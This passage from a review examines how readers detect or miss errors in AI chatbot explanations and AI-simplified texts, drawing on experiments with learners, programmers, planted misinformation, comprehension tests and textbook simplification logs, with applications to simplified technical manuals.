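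Some learners checked an answer only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often, although they may have trusted it less because they had found errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, cite two further reasons from earlier work: learners have too much to think about at once, and they put short-term gains first.

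Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors reduced accuracy on the practice problems more for women and for people who knew less about statistics. The result for non-native speakers is worrying for technical documentation, because they are among the main users of plainer manuals. They may have struggled to follow the chatbot's English, in which case simpler wording would help them catch errors. Or they may have blamed their own English when an answer seemed wrong.

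Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief that they can succeed at a task (self-efficacy). Li suggests that teachers might wait to introduce chatbots until students know the basics of a concept. This advice is hard to apply to manuals, because people usually ask for a simpler version when they lack the basics.

### Maths learners who gained from faulty feedback

At the same 2025 conference, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented *When LLMs Hallucinate*, whose result seems to point the other way. They preregistered their trial, recording their plans before collecting the data. On an online tutoring platform, 252 learners worked on twelve maths problems. The researchers randomly assigned each learner to receive accurate AI feedback, feedback with errors in half of the cases, feedback with errors every time, or no feedback. They measured learning as the change in average score between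 a test before the lessons and identical questions afterwards.

Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The extended abstract lists no significant gain for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time.

Steinbach and colleagues think that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought harder as a result. In support of this, these learners took longer over the problems and were more confused than the group without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors.

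The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. Confusion can also slow people down without making them think more deeply. The wrong feedback may also have contained useful material, since an explanation that solves an equation correctly up to the last line still demonstrates most of the method. Learners who gave the feedback as a whole a low accuracy rating may not have been able to point to the mistakes.

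It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because the extended abstract contradicts itself. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two groups rated theirs. According to a later sentence, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments made different comparisons, which may account for part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, whereas the surprising result in the maths trial is that faulty feedback was better than none. Both results can be true if wrong feedback is much worse than right feedback but still makes learners go back over a problem. The timing also differed, since the statistics scores come from problems people solved while the chatbot misled them, and the maths scores come from a test afterwards.

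How often errors occur probably matters too. If every explanation is wrong, a learner only has to realise that the source is bad, but if most are right, the learner has to work out which ones are wrong. Someone who checks three explanations carefully enough to catch any error has a 100% chance of finding at least one if every explanation is wrong, about 88% if half are, and about 14% if one in 20 is (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). A careful person who checks three answers from a fairly good chatbot will therefore usually find nothing wrong and may stop checking.

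This would fit the maths trial, in which only the half-wrong feedback had no reported gain. But a significant result in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. With about 63 learners in each, chance could also have produced the pattern.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides some more direct evidence about an assistant's record by comparing helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants. Participants first answered a set of questions alone, then discussed some of them with an assistant. The researchers chose the discussion questions so that participants had initially got half of them right. Participants' confidence moved about 14 percentage points further towards a helpful assistant's answer than towards a mixed one's. They also adopted the helpful assistant's answer more often, but this difference was not statistically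 significant (p = 0.086). A mixed record therefore seems to reduce an assistant's influence, but people still adopted the assistant's answer 79% of the time.

Prior knowledge helps people recognise errors, but it may not explain much of the disagreement. In the maths trial, learners who scored higher on the first test were better at identifying wrong feedback. Yet prior knowledge did not significantly change the feedback's effect on how much they learned, how long they took or how confused they were. Prior knowledge could also explain the disagreement only if the maths learners knew more about their subject than the statistics learners knew about theirs, and scores on two different tests cannot establish that.

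Maths problems may also make mistakes easier to see. If feedback gives x = 4 as the solution to 2x + 3 = 9, a learner can put 4 into the equation and get 11. Feedback also comes after an attempt, so learners have their own answer to compare with it. Learners can't check a wrong statement about a statistical concept in these ways. For example, many people wrongly believe that a p-value is the probability that a result is due to chance, and a student who believes this can still calculate p-values correctly.

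Readers discover some errors in manuals in the same way, but discover others too late. If a simplified version of the filter procedure tells the reader to turn the bowl the wrong way, the bowl won't come off and the reader will try the other direction. If it leaves out the instruction to wait until the pressure reaches 0 bar, everything seems to work until the bowl flies off. To measure how much this difference matters, researchers would have to plant both kinds of error in the same text, which neither experiment did.

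### Programmers checking ChatGPT's answers

Programmers have an unusually good way of checking an explanation, because they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) studied how well this works. They first gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers by comparing them with the accepted human answers and other sources, such as official documentation.

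GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the 52% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors may have persisted in later models. ChatGPT answered 45% of the most viewed questions incorrectly, compared with 58% of the least viewed. It also did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect) than on older ones (47%). This fits the prediction that models make more errors about things that appear rarely or never in their training text.

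Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The pairs covered eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The programmers had 20 minutes and averaged about five questions each. They could search the web and test code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. All 12 tried out code from at least one answer.

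The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 15% for statistics learners, because the programmers' whole task was to judge correctness, while the learners were trying to solve problems. The programmers also only had to recognise that an answer was wrong, so someone who spotted one of an answer's three errors could still count as successful. Since the 12 programmers assessed only 56 pairs of answers, a few different judgments would have changed the result noticeably.

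Running code exposes some errors better than others. A computer usually rejects code with a syntax error, which breaks the rules of the programming language, but only 2% of ChatGPT's code errors were of this kind. Wrong logic made up 48%, and code with wrong logic often runs but does the wrong thing. Readers cannot test an explanation by running it. The most common fault, found in 54% of the incorrect answers, was misunderstanding the question or a concept in it. Programmers often missed errors when checking an answer meant running it in a programming environment or reading long documentation.

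When Kabir and colleagues asked the programmers why they had missed errors, seven mentioned how logical, thorough and easy to read ChatGPT's explanations were, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. But the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking an incorrect answer. This is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because the sample was tiny and the programmers could skip questions on unfamiliar topics. Those most likely to be fooled may have skipped the hardest questions.

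The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were incorrect. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so someone choosing among its answers at random would have picked an incorrect one about 63% of the time. The programmers rated the human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

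They could also tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, mostly from its formal language, structure and length. Even so, they evidently missed some of ChatGPT's errors.

### Planted errors in a summary

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people from two universities to complete three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible misinformation. In one task, participants had the source text and could check a simplification against it.

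| Task | Example of misinformation | What people could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert | Matches come third on the Moon, although experts rank them last because nothing burns without oxygen | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | Sneezing flushes out "cells" (the article has "particulates") | The article |
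| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | Wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in the city | The web |

The summary task resembles simplification most closely. Liu and colleagues planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and counted how many remained in each person's summary. They planted 20 errors for Copenhagen. For the survival task, they compared people's rankings with and without the chatbot.

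The number of surviving errors measures harm, but it doesn't directly show how many errors people detected. Someone could have removed an error without noticing it by leaving out the sentence about what sneezing flushes out, or noticed an error but run out of time to fix it.

Liu and colleagues focused more on what people did during the task. They recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing and copying, divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and used software to group similar stretches. Then they looked for groups in which people had kept unusually many or few errors.

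In the summary task, people who kept few errors tended to read the article before using the chatbot, and to edit the chatbot's text in detail. People who kept many errors tended to scroll quickly and paste long passages. One of them reported giving the chatbot's summary a "rough review" and finding it "basically consistent with the article". In the trip-planning task, people who kept many errors copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few copied or pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted.

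A rough comparison of a simplified manual with its source could easily miss one wrong unit or one missing condition, because the two texts would still mostly agree.

These habits may be signs of overreliance rather than causes. A person who understands the article can read it closely and recognise the errors, so forcing others to scroll more slowly might not help them. The conditions also encouraged haste. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and told them to use it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that quick acceptance may have been a way to manage time, and that they have too little data to predict who will rely too much on a chatbot.

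### Doubts that do not lead to checking

Some people in the survival task noticed that something was wrong and kept the error anyway. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern among nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot, in which they paused for a long time, then typed and revised questions to it, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" A participant who had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me".

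The chatbot had instructions to defend its ranking with convincing but false reasons, so asking it for an explanation could only produce more misinformation. By Blanchard and colleagues' definition, people who asked doubted the answer but did not verify it, because verification requires another source.

An ordinary chatbot may correct itself when challenged, but there is little evidence that this helps much. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 participants answered questions with the help of ChatGPT. When it gave an incorrect answer, they sided with it in nine cases and against it in four. Asking follow-up questions did not measurably improve their accuracy. They changed only three of 47 answers, all from wrong to right. These are too few cases to rule out a useful improvement.

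Participants in the same study reported that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced how much they relied on an answer. An inconsistency, such as ChatGPT changing its answer to the same question, can reveal an error to a reader who lacks the knowledge to spot it otherwise. Explanations are a less reliable guide. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that explanations alone can increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, perhaps because an answer with an explanation feels complete even though it is no easier to check.

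A user who asks the reason for a step in a manual could therefore end up worse off. Suppose a simplified filter procedure wrongly tells the reader to unscrew the bowl before opening the drain valve. If a doubtful reader asks why, the answer might be that this order "keeps dirt out of the drain". The reason is false, but it sounds mechanical and specific, and it answers the question.

People may also underestimate how much an answer has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants were largely sceptical of the summaries and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. Researchers who only ask people whether they treat AI explanations with caution may therefore overestimate how cautious they are.

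The two findings are compatible because a conflict between sources prompts people to choose. When participants saw a disagreement, they could act on their scepticism, but without one they may have had no particular occasion to do so. A reader who has only a simplified manual usually sees no disagreement either.

### Errors that become memories

People often read instructions some time before they use them, so a wrong explanation can also do harm by changing what they remember. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people who first saw an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. A fifth group did neither.

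The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. People who talked to it were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest conditions. People who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the comparison groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

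Each group had only about 36 people on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the summary. Participants had also seen the accurate article first, so they could compare the misleading summary with a correct memory. Many people who ask for a simplified manual have given up on the original or never opened it, so a wrong simplification is the first version they learn.

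The chatbot's stronger effect suggests that asking a chatbot questions about a manual after reading it carries a risk. In a conversation, a person may see the same false detail several times and repeat it in their own words. However, the experiment compared whole conversations with whole summaries, so its results cannot show whether the stronger effect came from taking part in a conversation or from spending longer on the false information.

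### Planted and natural errors

Most of these experiments used planted errors, because researchers need to know exactly what is wrong before they can measure who notices. Planted errors may be harder to detect than natural ones. For example, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) used a deceptive assistant that was instructed to change numbers and dates, reverse causes and effects, and draw false conclusions from real details in a video. It was also told to get most details right but "insert a crucial false detail", to sound certain, and never to use words such as "maybe".

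An ordinary model, which is not designed to deceive, sometimes hedges its wrong answers, contradicts itself or makes an obvious mistake. Experiments with deceptive assistants may therefore underestimate how often people detect natural errors in general. Their detection rates could still be about right for the most convincing natural errors, which matter most to a reader.

Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. The survival task's ranking for the Moon moved oxygen tanks from first place to eighth, an error that a model would be unlikely to make by accident. Liu and colleagues left some items in place so that people would not realise too quickly that the chatbot was unreliable, and they accept that their misinformation does not fully reproduce natural hallucinations.

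Natural errors have a different disadvantage, because researchers have to find them. Kabir and colleagues, who used real ChatGPT answers, may have missed some errors, just as the pharmacists missed some in the injection guidelines.

### Following a procedure from a simplified manual

None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review had people carry out a physical procedure from an AI-simplified manual. The tasks included answering quizzes, choosing cars, making medical judgments and writing text. These tasks gave people time to reconsider, and nothing they did could injure them.

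The difference could make errors easier or harder to detect. Someone working on a machine can see the gauge, feel resistance in a valve and notice that a part in the instructions does not exist, much as a maths learner can test an equation. But someone holding a wrench and a phone may be less willing to open the original manual, and some clues appear only after the damage is done.

Accuracy scores for a simplified text would not be enough to predict how well readers do with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions and decide what care to seek. The participants did worse than the same models alone, and no better than people who relied on their usual resources. Useful information from a model can evidently fail to reach the person using it, and the same could happen with a correct simplification.

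An experiment with the filter procedure would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could build a copy of the device with no compressed air inside and a gauge they control. Some participants would receive the source text, some a sound simplification, and others a simplification that leaves out the wait for 0 bar or gives a false reason for it. The researchers would record doubt (who questions the instruction), checking (who looks it up in the original) and reliance (who unscrews the bowl while the gauge still shows pressure).

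Researchers could use the source text and the sound simplification to measure how many people make the same mistake without any AI error, and how many distrust a correct instruction. To tell a detection rate of 15% from one of 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference, they would need about 120 people for each version. Comparing just two versions would take about 240 people, more than the 177 that Li and colleagues recruited, and each person would need time with the device.

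## Experiments on how well people understand simplified texts

A simplified text can contain errors and still leave people better informed than an accurate text that they cannot follow. Researchers test this by giving some people a simplified text and others the original or a human-written version, and then asking everyone questions about the content. These experiments provide the best evidence in favour of AI simplification. They use ordinary AI output with whatever errors it contains, but few of the researchers set out to measure how those errors affected readers.

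### Google's randomised study

The largest experiment comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts, including medical abstracts, a rental contract, tax rules and news about space probes. Participants had no background in the subjects they read about.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model, simplified the texts by following instructions that other Gemini models had refined. In each round, Flash simplified a set of practice texts, which averaged 62 words. One model rated the results for readability from 1 to 10. A second split each original into single claims, looked for every claim in the simplified version, and listed anything the original did not support. It gave four penalty points for a false addition, two for a missing claim and one for a lost detail.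 A third model then rewrote the instructions to improve the score. Guidroz and colleagues stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores no longer rose.

This process limits errors but doesn't rule them out. The score for a set of instructions was the average readability rating minus a tenth of the average penalty. One false addition per text therefore lowered the score by 0.4 points, so instructions that made texts one point more readable would have scored higher even if they caused two more false additions per text.

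In the experiment, people saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and some could look back at the text while answering. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers wrote the questions from the originals without seeing the simplified versions, so they could not favour details that the model had kept.

Among people who could look back, those with the original text answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those with the simplified text 48.2%. The gain was 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.3, and it varied greatly by subject:

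| Subject | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research from the PubMed database | +14.6 |
| Finance | +5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 |
| Law | +3.5 |
| Biology, and literature and philosophy | about −2 on average (estimate) |

The last row is an estimate based on the overall gain of 3.9. If each subject is weighted by its number of participants, an overall gain that low implies that these two subjects averaged a small loss. That loss may well be due to chance, and so may some of the smaller gains, because even the figure for PubMed is uncertain by about six points either way.

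Simplification helped most with questions that few people could answer from the original. On one question about a lung disease, it raised the share of correct answers by 38 percentage points. Simplifying manuals full of unexplained terms may therefore help readers as much as simplifying the PubMed texts did, but there is less to gain from simplifying manuals already written in short, plain steps.

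The overall gain is modest. Guessing among five options scores 20% on average, so if people either know an answer or guess at random, those with the original knew about 30% of the answers and those with the simplified text about 35%. The participants were answering a paid survey and had no particular need for the information. Someone with a broken machine would presumably read either version more carefully, which could make the benefit of simplification larger or smaller.

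The gain remained at about four points when people could not look back at the text, although both groups scored up to nine points lower. Guidroz and colleagues kept the texts short because longer ones in their pilot studies seemed to turn the task into a search for information. People using a manual often have to search it, and the experiment does not show whether simplification helps them do so.

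### Confidence rose more widely than accuracy

People who read simplified texts also rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale and rated the questions 0.33 points easier. Confidence rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, although accuracy in those subjects apparently did not, which fits the easiness effect. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that greater confidence is not a good proxy for greater comprehension.

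For a manual, the worrying case is a reader who feels readier to start work but knows no more about the steps.

### A chat followed by a personal summary

A smaller experiment with a newer model produced a favourable result. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read six summaries of medical reviews. The first three were plain language summaries by experts, published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. For each of the other three, participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract, then read a new AI summary that took their questions into account.

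People answered the comprehension questions by selecting every correct option. Out of 12 points, they averaged 9.83 with the chat and AI summaries and 9.03 with the experts' summaries, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with the AI and 13 scored lower.

The test favoured the experts in one respect, because Chan and colleagues chose questions that people could answer from the expert's plain language summary alone, and the AI never saw it. But the experts' summaries may not have been hard to beat. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports that studies have found Cochrane's summaries generally difficult to read and varied in how well they follow its guidelines.

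Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Chan and colleagues fixed the order because they thought talking to a chatbot might teach people skills they would then use on the experts' summaries. Scores did not rise steadily within either set of three, which counts against a large practice effect but does not exclude one. The chat also gave people extra time with the material, and the AI summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against the experts' 398. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the chat, the personalisation and the shorter text.

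Five people scored more than one point lower with the AI. Chan and colleagues read their conversations and found several ways in which the chatbot may have misled them:

- One person asked about a review of health programmes in childcare centres. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The person then chose answers that contradicted the review.
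- In another chat, the chatbot emphasised that doctors recommend a treatment for children older than two. The question was about safety in children younger than two, and the person chose the older group.
- A third person asked only for definitions of terms, then missed several questions about results and side effects.

These declines may partly be chance, since the five people had averaged 11 out of 12 with the experts' summaries and had little room to improve. But the first two cases suggest that a chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. Someone who asks why a filter has a drain valve might get a correct account of drain valves in general and still misunderstand when to open the one on their filter.

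### An experiment in which human summaries did better

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found that people understood human-written summaries of medical abstracts better than GPT-4's. They took 50 abstracts that already had human-written plain language summaries and had GPT-4 write six more for each, following different instructions. They then recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. People answered the same three questions whichever version they read, and those who read the human summaries answered significantly more of them correctly.

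The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Guo and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
| Chat before the AI summary | No | Yes |
| AI summaries tailored to the reader | No | Yes |
| Length of AI summaries | Longer than the human ones | Shorter than the human ones |
| Order | Each reader saw only one version of a summary | Human summaries always came first |
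| Topics of the questions | Motivation, methods and results | Motivation and results |
| Better understood | Human summaries | AI summaries |

The results could differ because GPT-5.2 is a much more capable model than GPT-4, or because the chat let people ask about whatever confused them. Length could also explain the difference, since people in both experiments understood the shorter summaries better. But length cannot fully explain why simplification helps, because Google's simplified PubMed texts were longer than the originals and still helped.

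The questions may also have affected the results. Guo and colleagues had another model, Llama 3, write them and then reviewed them by hand, but they do not say which version of each text the questions were based on. If it was the human summary, GPT-4 was at a disadvantage, because its summaries could be accurate and still leave out the answer.

Response quality is a smaller concern. Guo and colleagues compared the summaries using 1,346 responses, of which only 459 passed their stricter checks for attention and a typical completion time. Careless answers usually make a difference between groups harder to detect, so they are unlikely to have created the advantage for human summaries.

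Google's comparison is more relevant to someone with a difficult manual than those in Guo and Chan, which compared AI summaries with plain versions written by people. Most manuals have no such version, so the alternative to an AI simplification is the original.

### Ratings are a poor guide to understanding

The people in Guo and colleagues' experiment did not seem to notice that they understood the AI summaries less well. They rated GPT-4's summaries about as simple, coherent and faithful as the human-written ones. GPT-4's summaries also scored as easier on readability formulas, which mostly count syllables and words. When Guo and colleagues told GPT-4 to focus on simplicity, readers rated the resulting summaries the least simple of all the versions.

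When someone rated a summary's faithfulness one standard deviation higher, their comprehension score tended to be about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But people may rate a summary more highly because they understand it, so the ratings need not reflect the quality of the text.

Chan and colleagues found no correlation between ratings and comprehension, but with only 50 people, they could easily have missed a weak one, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that a high rating is weak evidence that a particular reader has understood.

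Readers in Chan and colleagues' experiment rated the AI summaries higher than the experts' summaries on all nine measures, including faithfulness to the scientific abstract (4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.05). The faithfulness ratings were impressions, and most lay readers would find it hard to compare a summary with a technical abstract. Chan and colleagues report accuracy scores only for summaries from separate tests, so it is unclear whether the readers were right.

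Familiarity with a subject may not make people better judges of their own understanding. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people who called themselves experts on a topic answered the fewest questions correctly. Chan and colleagues also found lower scores among people who reported more familiarity, but this result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the many relationships they tested.

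Many other studies of simplification rely on ratings alone. The review *Large language models and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in which ChatGPT rewrote letters from hospital clinics. Fifteen patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 with ChatGPT's versions and 2.61 with the originals. All 15 preferred the simplified letters, although four of five readability formulas showed no significant difference. The large gap in ratings probably reflects some real improvement, but ratings don't measure how often the representatives misunderstood a diagnosis.

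In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, readers with scientific backgrounds mostly found GPT-4o mini's versions of computer science summaries easier to understand than the originals. The paper prints some of the texts they compared, and two of the simplified versions change the meaning. One original says that "the notion of correctness is not intuitively clear" for machine translation, meaning that people could define a correct translation in several ways. GPT-4o mini wrote that the idea of correctness "is not easy to understand", which makes it sound like a difficult concept. In another summary, it changed an F1 score of 86.6% to an "accuracy" of 86.6%. F1 combines precision (the share of a program's results that are right) with recall (the share of the right results that it finds), so it is not the same as accuracy, but a reader from another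 field would be unlikely to know that.

Computer scientists later edited some of the simplified summaries and restored technical terms, such as "computational lexicon" where GPT-4o mini had written "computer-based dictionary". The edited versions scored almost one grade level harder on a readability formula (13.0 compared with 12.1). The researchers did not show them to readers like those in the original experiment, so it is unclear whether the added precision made them harder to understand.

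### Support for the added explanations

Chan and colleagues also tested how well five models' summaries held up when software checked them claim by claim. The software separated claims that restated the abstract from claims that added an explanation. It checked the restatements against the abstract, which gives a faithfulness score, and the explanations against medical literature, which gives a factuality score. GPT-5.2 scored as follows:

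| Information GPT-5.2 had about the reader | Faithfulness | Factuality of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Survey answers | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| The same answers written as a personal story | 0.923 | 0.488 |
| The reader's needs on a similar text | 0.947 | 0.530 |
| A similar reader's needs on a similar text | 0.947 | 0.533 |

To score factuality, the software retrieved five snippets from PubMed for each explanation, and GPT-5.2 judged whether they supported the claim. A true statement scored zero if none of the snippets supported it, so a factuality score of 0.642 does not mean that 36% of the explanations were false. Research papers rarely explain basic terms, so a correct definition of "placebo" could fail this test.

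The scores are even harder to interpret because partly supported claims earned half a point. A score of 0.509 could mean that about half of the explanations had full support and the rest had none, or that nearly all had partial support. GPT-5.2's judgments matched those of most of the medical annotators on 90.9% of a sample of 77 claims, so the judging seems reasonably reliable.

The gap between faithfulness and factuality fits the prediction that models restate a text more reliably than they explain it. But part of the gap comes from how the two were measured. The abstract always contains the evidence for an accurate restatement, while a search for five snippets may miss the evidence for a true explanation.

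The fall in factuality with personalisation is more informative, since the method of checking stayed the same. It occurred in all five models with every kind of personalisation that Chan and colleagues tried. Explanations tailored to a particular reader may have contained more guesswork, or they may have added true statements about everyday matters that PubMed does not cover. To tell these apart, someone would have to check whether the unsupported explanations are false.

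### What a comprehension test can miss

A comprehension test covers only part of a text, as Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) point out about their own questions in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* In their example, the original passage quotes a roboticist saying that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash into the ground if it loses radio contact. The simplified passage applies this to any drone. One question asks what happens to a "typical drone", and readers of either version can answer correctly, although readers of the simplified version now have a false belief about drones with better safety systems.

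Agrawal and Carpuat also let people answer that the passage did not support any of the options. This reveals some omissions, because people who cannot find the answer do not have to guess. Even with the best of the specially trained systems they tested, people gave this answer to at least 14% of the questions. Those systems are old, but the option would be just as useful in tests of current models.

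Guidroz and colleagues did not offer this option, and they report no human check of the simplified texts in their experiment. August and colleagues, by contrast, corrected the errors they found in their AI summaries before anyone read them. Google's readers therefore received any errors that the model had made. The published texts contain several doubtful changes:

| Original wording | Simplified wording | Difference |
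|---|---|---|
| A lung disease is "increasingly recognized" | It is "becoming more common" | Doctors may diagnose a disease more often without more people having it. |
| Solid tumours show "a 9% overall response rate" to a cancer therapy | The therapy has "only a 9% success rate overall" | The figure now seems to cover every kind of cancer. |
| Rapid malaria tests are "a more accessible alternative" | They are "a better option" | A test can be easier to obtain and use without being better at finding malaria. |
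| The "specificity" of malaria tests | "how accurate they are" | Specificity is only the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. |
| A "nonresident alien" cannot take a standard tax deduction | The term means "someone not a US citizen living in the US" | Many non-citizens who live in the US count as residents for tax. |

None of the eight questions about these four texts covers a changed detail. A permanent resident could answer both tax questions correctly and still wrongly conclude that they can't take the standard deduction. The 38-point gain came from the lung disease text. People evidently learned more from the simplified version, but it may also have misled them into thinking that the disease is spreading.

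A test with few questions is likely to miss an error. If one of a procedure's 20 details is wrong and a test covers two details chosen at random, the test has a 10% chance of including the wrong one. Suppose a simplified version of the filter procedure leaves out the instruction to wait for 0 bar. A reader could score 100% on questions about which valve to close first and how tightly to screw on the bowl, and still be injured at step 3.

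Even when a question covers a changed detail, the average score can hide the effect of the change. For example, people who read the original might answer 100 questions correctly 44% of the time. If the simplified text raises this to 50% for 95 of the questions but contains the wrong answer to the other five, which everyone then gets wrong, the average still rises by 3.5 points, to 47.5%. In Google's experiment, people did worse on some questions after reading the simplified text, and Guidroz and colleagues say they would need a larger sample to tell whether distortion or chance was responsible.

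A wrong answer is also more dangerous when the person is sure of it. Guidroz and colleagues asked about confidence after every question, and researchers could use such data to count how often people are both confident and wrong. If confident errors on safety questions are more common with simplified texts, a higher average score would not be very reassuring.

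## Evidence from everyday use: tool logs, surveys and incidents

Researchers chose the texts and knew the right answers in the experiments above, but in everyday use people choose their own texts and usually nobody checks the results. Researchers then have to rely on tool logs, user surveys and reports of mistakes that someone happened to notice. This evidence describes real habits but reveals little about the errors that everyone missed.

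### Textbook passages that students simplified

VitalSource, which supplies electronic textbooks, added a Simplify button to its reading software in autumn 2024. A student highlights a passage, and a simpler version appears in a panel beside the page. *Improving Textbook Accessibility through AI Simplification* (Johnson, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) analysed 54,371 simplifications that 11,689 students requested in 2,082 textbooks over eight months. All the researchers work for VitalSource.

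GPT-4o wrote the simplifications. It was instructed to act as a helpful professor, lower the reading level by about four grades, and replace specialised terms with simpler and more general ones. The instructions set no length and did not forbid summarising. The software gave GPT-4o both the selected passage and the surrounding text, which should have reduced guessing about context, but the software did not check the simplification before the student saw it.

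The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 16.7 (above the usual undergraduate level) to 9.3 (roughly the level of a 14-year-old), almost twice the reduction in the instructions.

Johnson and colleagues used a similarity score to check whether the simplified passages kept their original meaning. Software turned each original and simplified passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the two lists matched. The average score was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

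The researchers needed a threshold for an acceptable simplification, because a score of 0.85 means little by itself. They sorted the pairs of texts into bands by score (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and drew 40 pairs at random from each. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated how similar the two texts in each pair were, from 0 to 5, without seeing the scores. A rating of 4 means "mostly equivalent, but some unimportant details differ". In every band from 0.7 upwards, all 40 pairs received at least a 4, so Johnson and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. Of all the pairs they analysed, 94.5% passed.

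The 94.5% figure is therefore the share of simplifications that scored as high as those another model had accepted. Johnson and colleagues read samples of o3's ratings and found them reasonable, but no students or independent experts in the textbooks' subjects judged the texts.

The threshold also separates good simplifications from bad ones poorly. Below it, o3 accepted 37 of 40 pairs that scored 0.6 to 0.7, and 31 of 40 that scored lower. If those shares hold for all 2,980 pairs below the threshold, about 330 of them were unacceptable. There could easily be more unacceptable pairs above it. If 1% of the roughly 50,800 passing pairs were unacceptable, that would be about 500, and there would be a 30% chance that none of them were among the 120 passing pairs o3 rated (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30).

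### Errors that a similarity score can hide

Johnson and colleagues also read some of the low-scoring pairs. When GPT-4o cut a passage to less than half its length, the simplified version often lacked examples and careful definitions, and sometimes lacked important qualifications. Among the low-scoring pairs, longer passages tended to lose a larger share of their words. Someone who pastes in a whole chapter of a manual may therefore lose more of the content than someone who pastes in a single instruction.

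The researchers saw no hallucinations in these heavily shortened passages, but a model is least likely to add material when it is mainly cutting. For the passages that grew by more than half, Johnson and colleagues say only that the meaning rarely changed and that the extra words were usually helpful elaboration.

Two of their published examples contain small errors of the kinds that matter in technical texts. In one, a psychology textbook says that once an animal begins a fixed-action pattern, an instinctive sequence of behaviour, it "usually continues" even if the trigger disappears. GPT-4o's version drops the "usually" and says the animal "keeps going". Johnson and colleagues rightly note that the main point of the passage survives.

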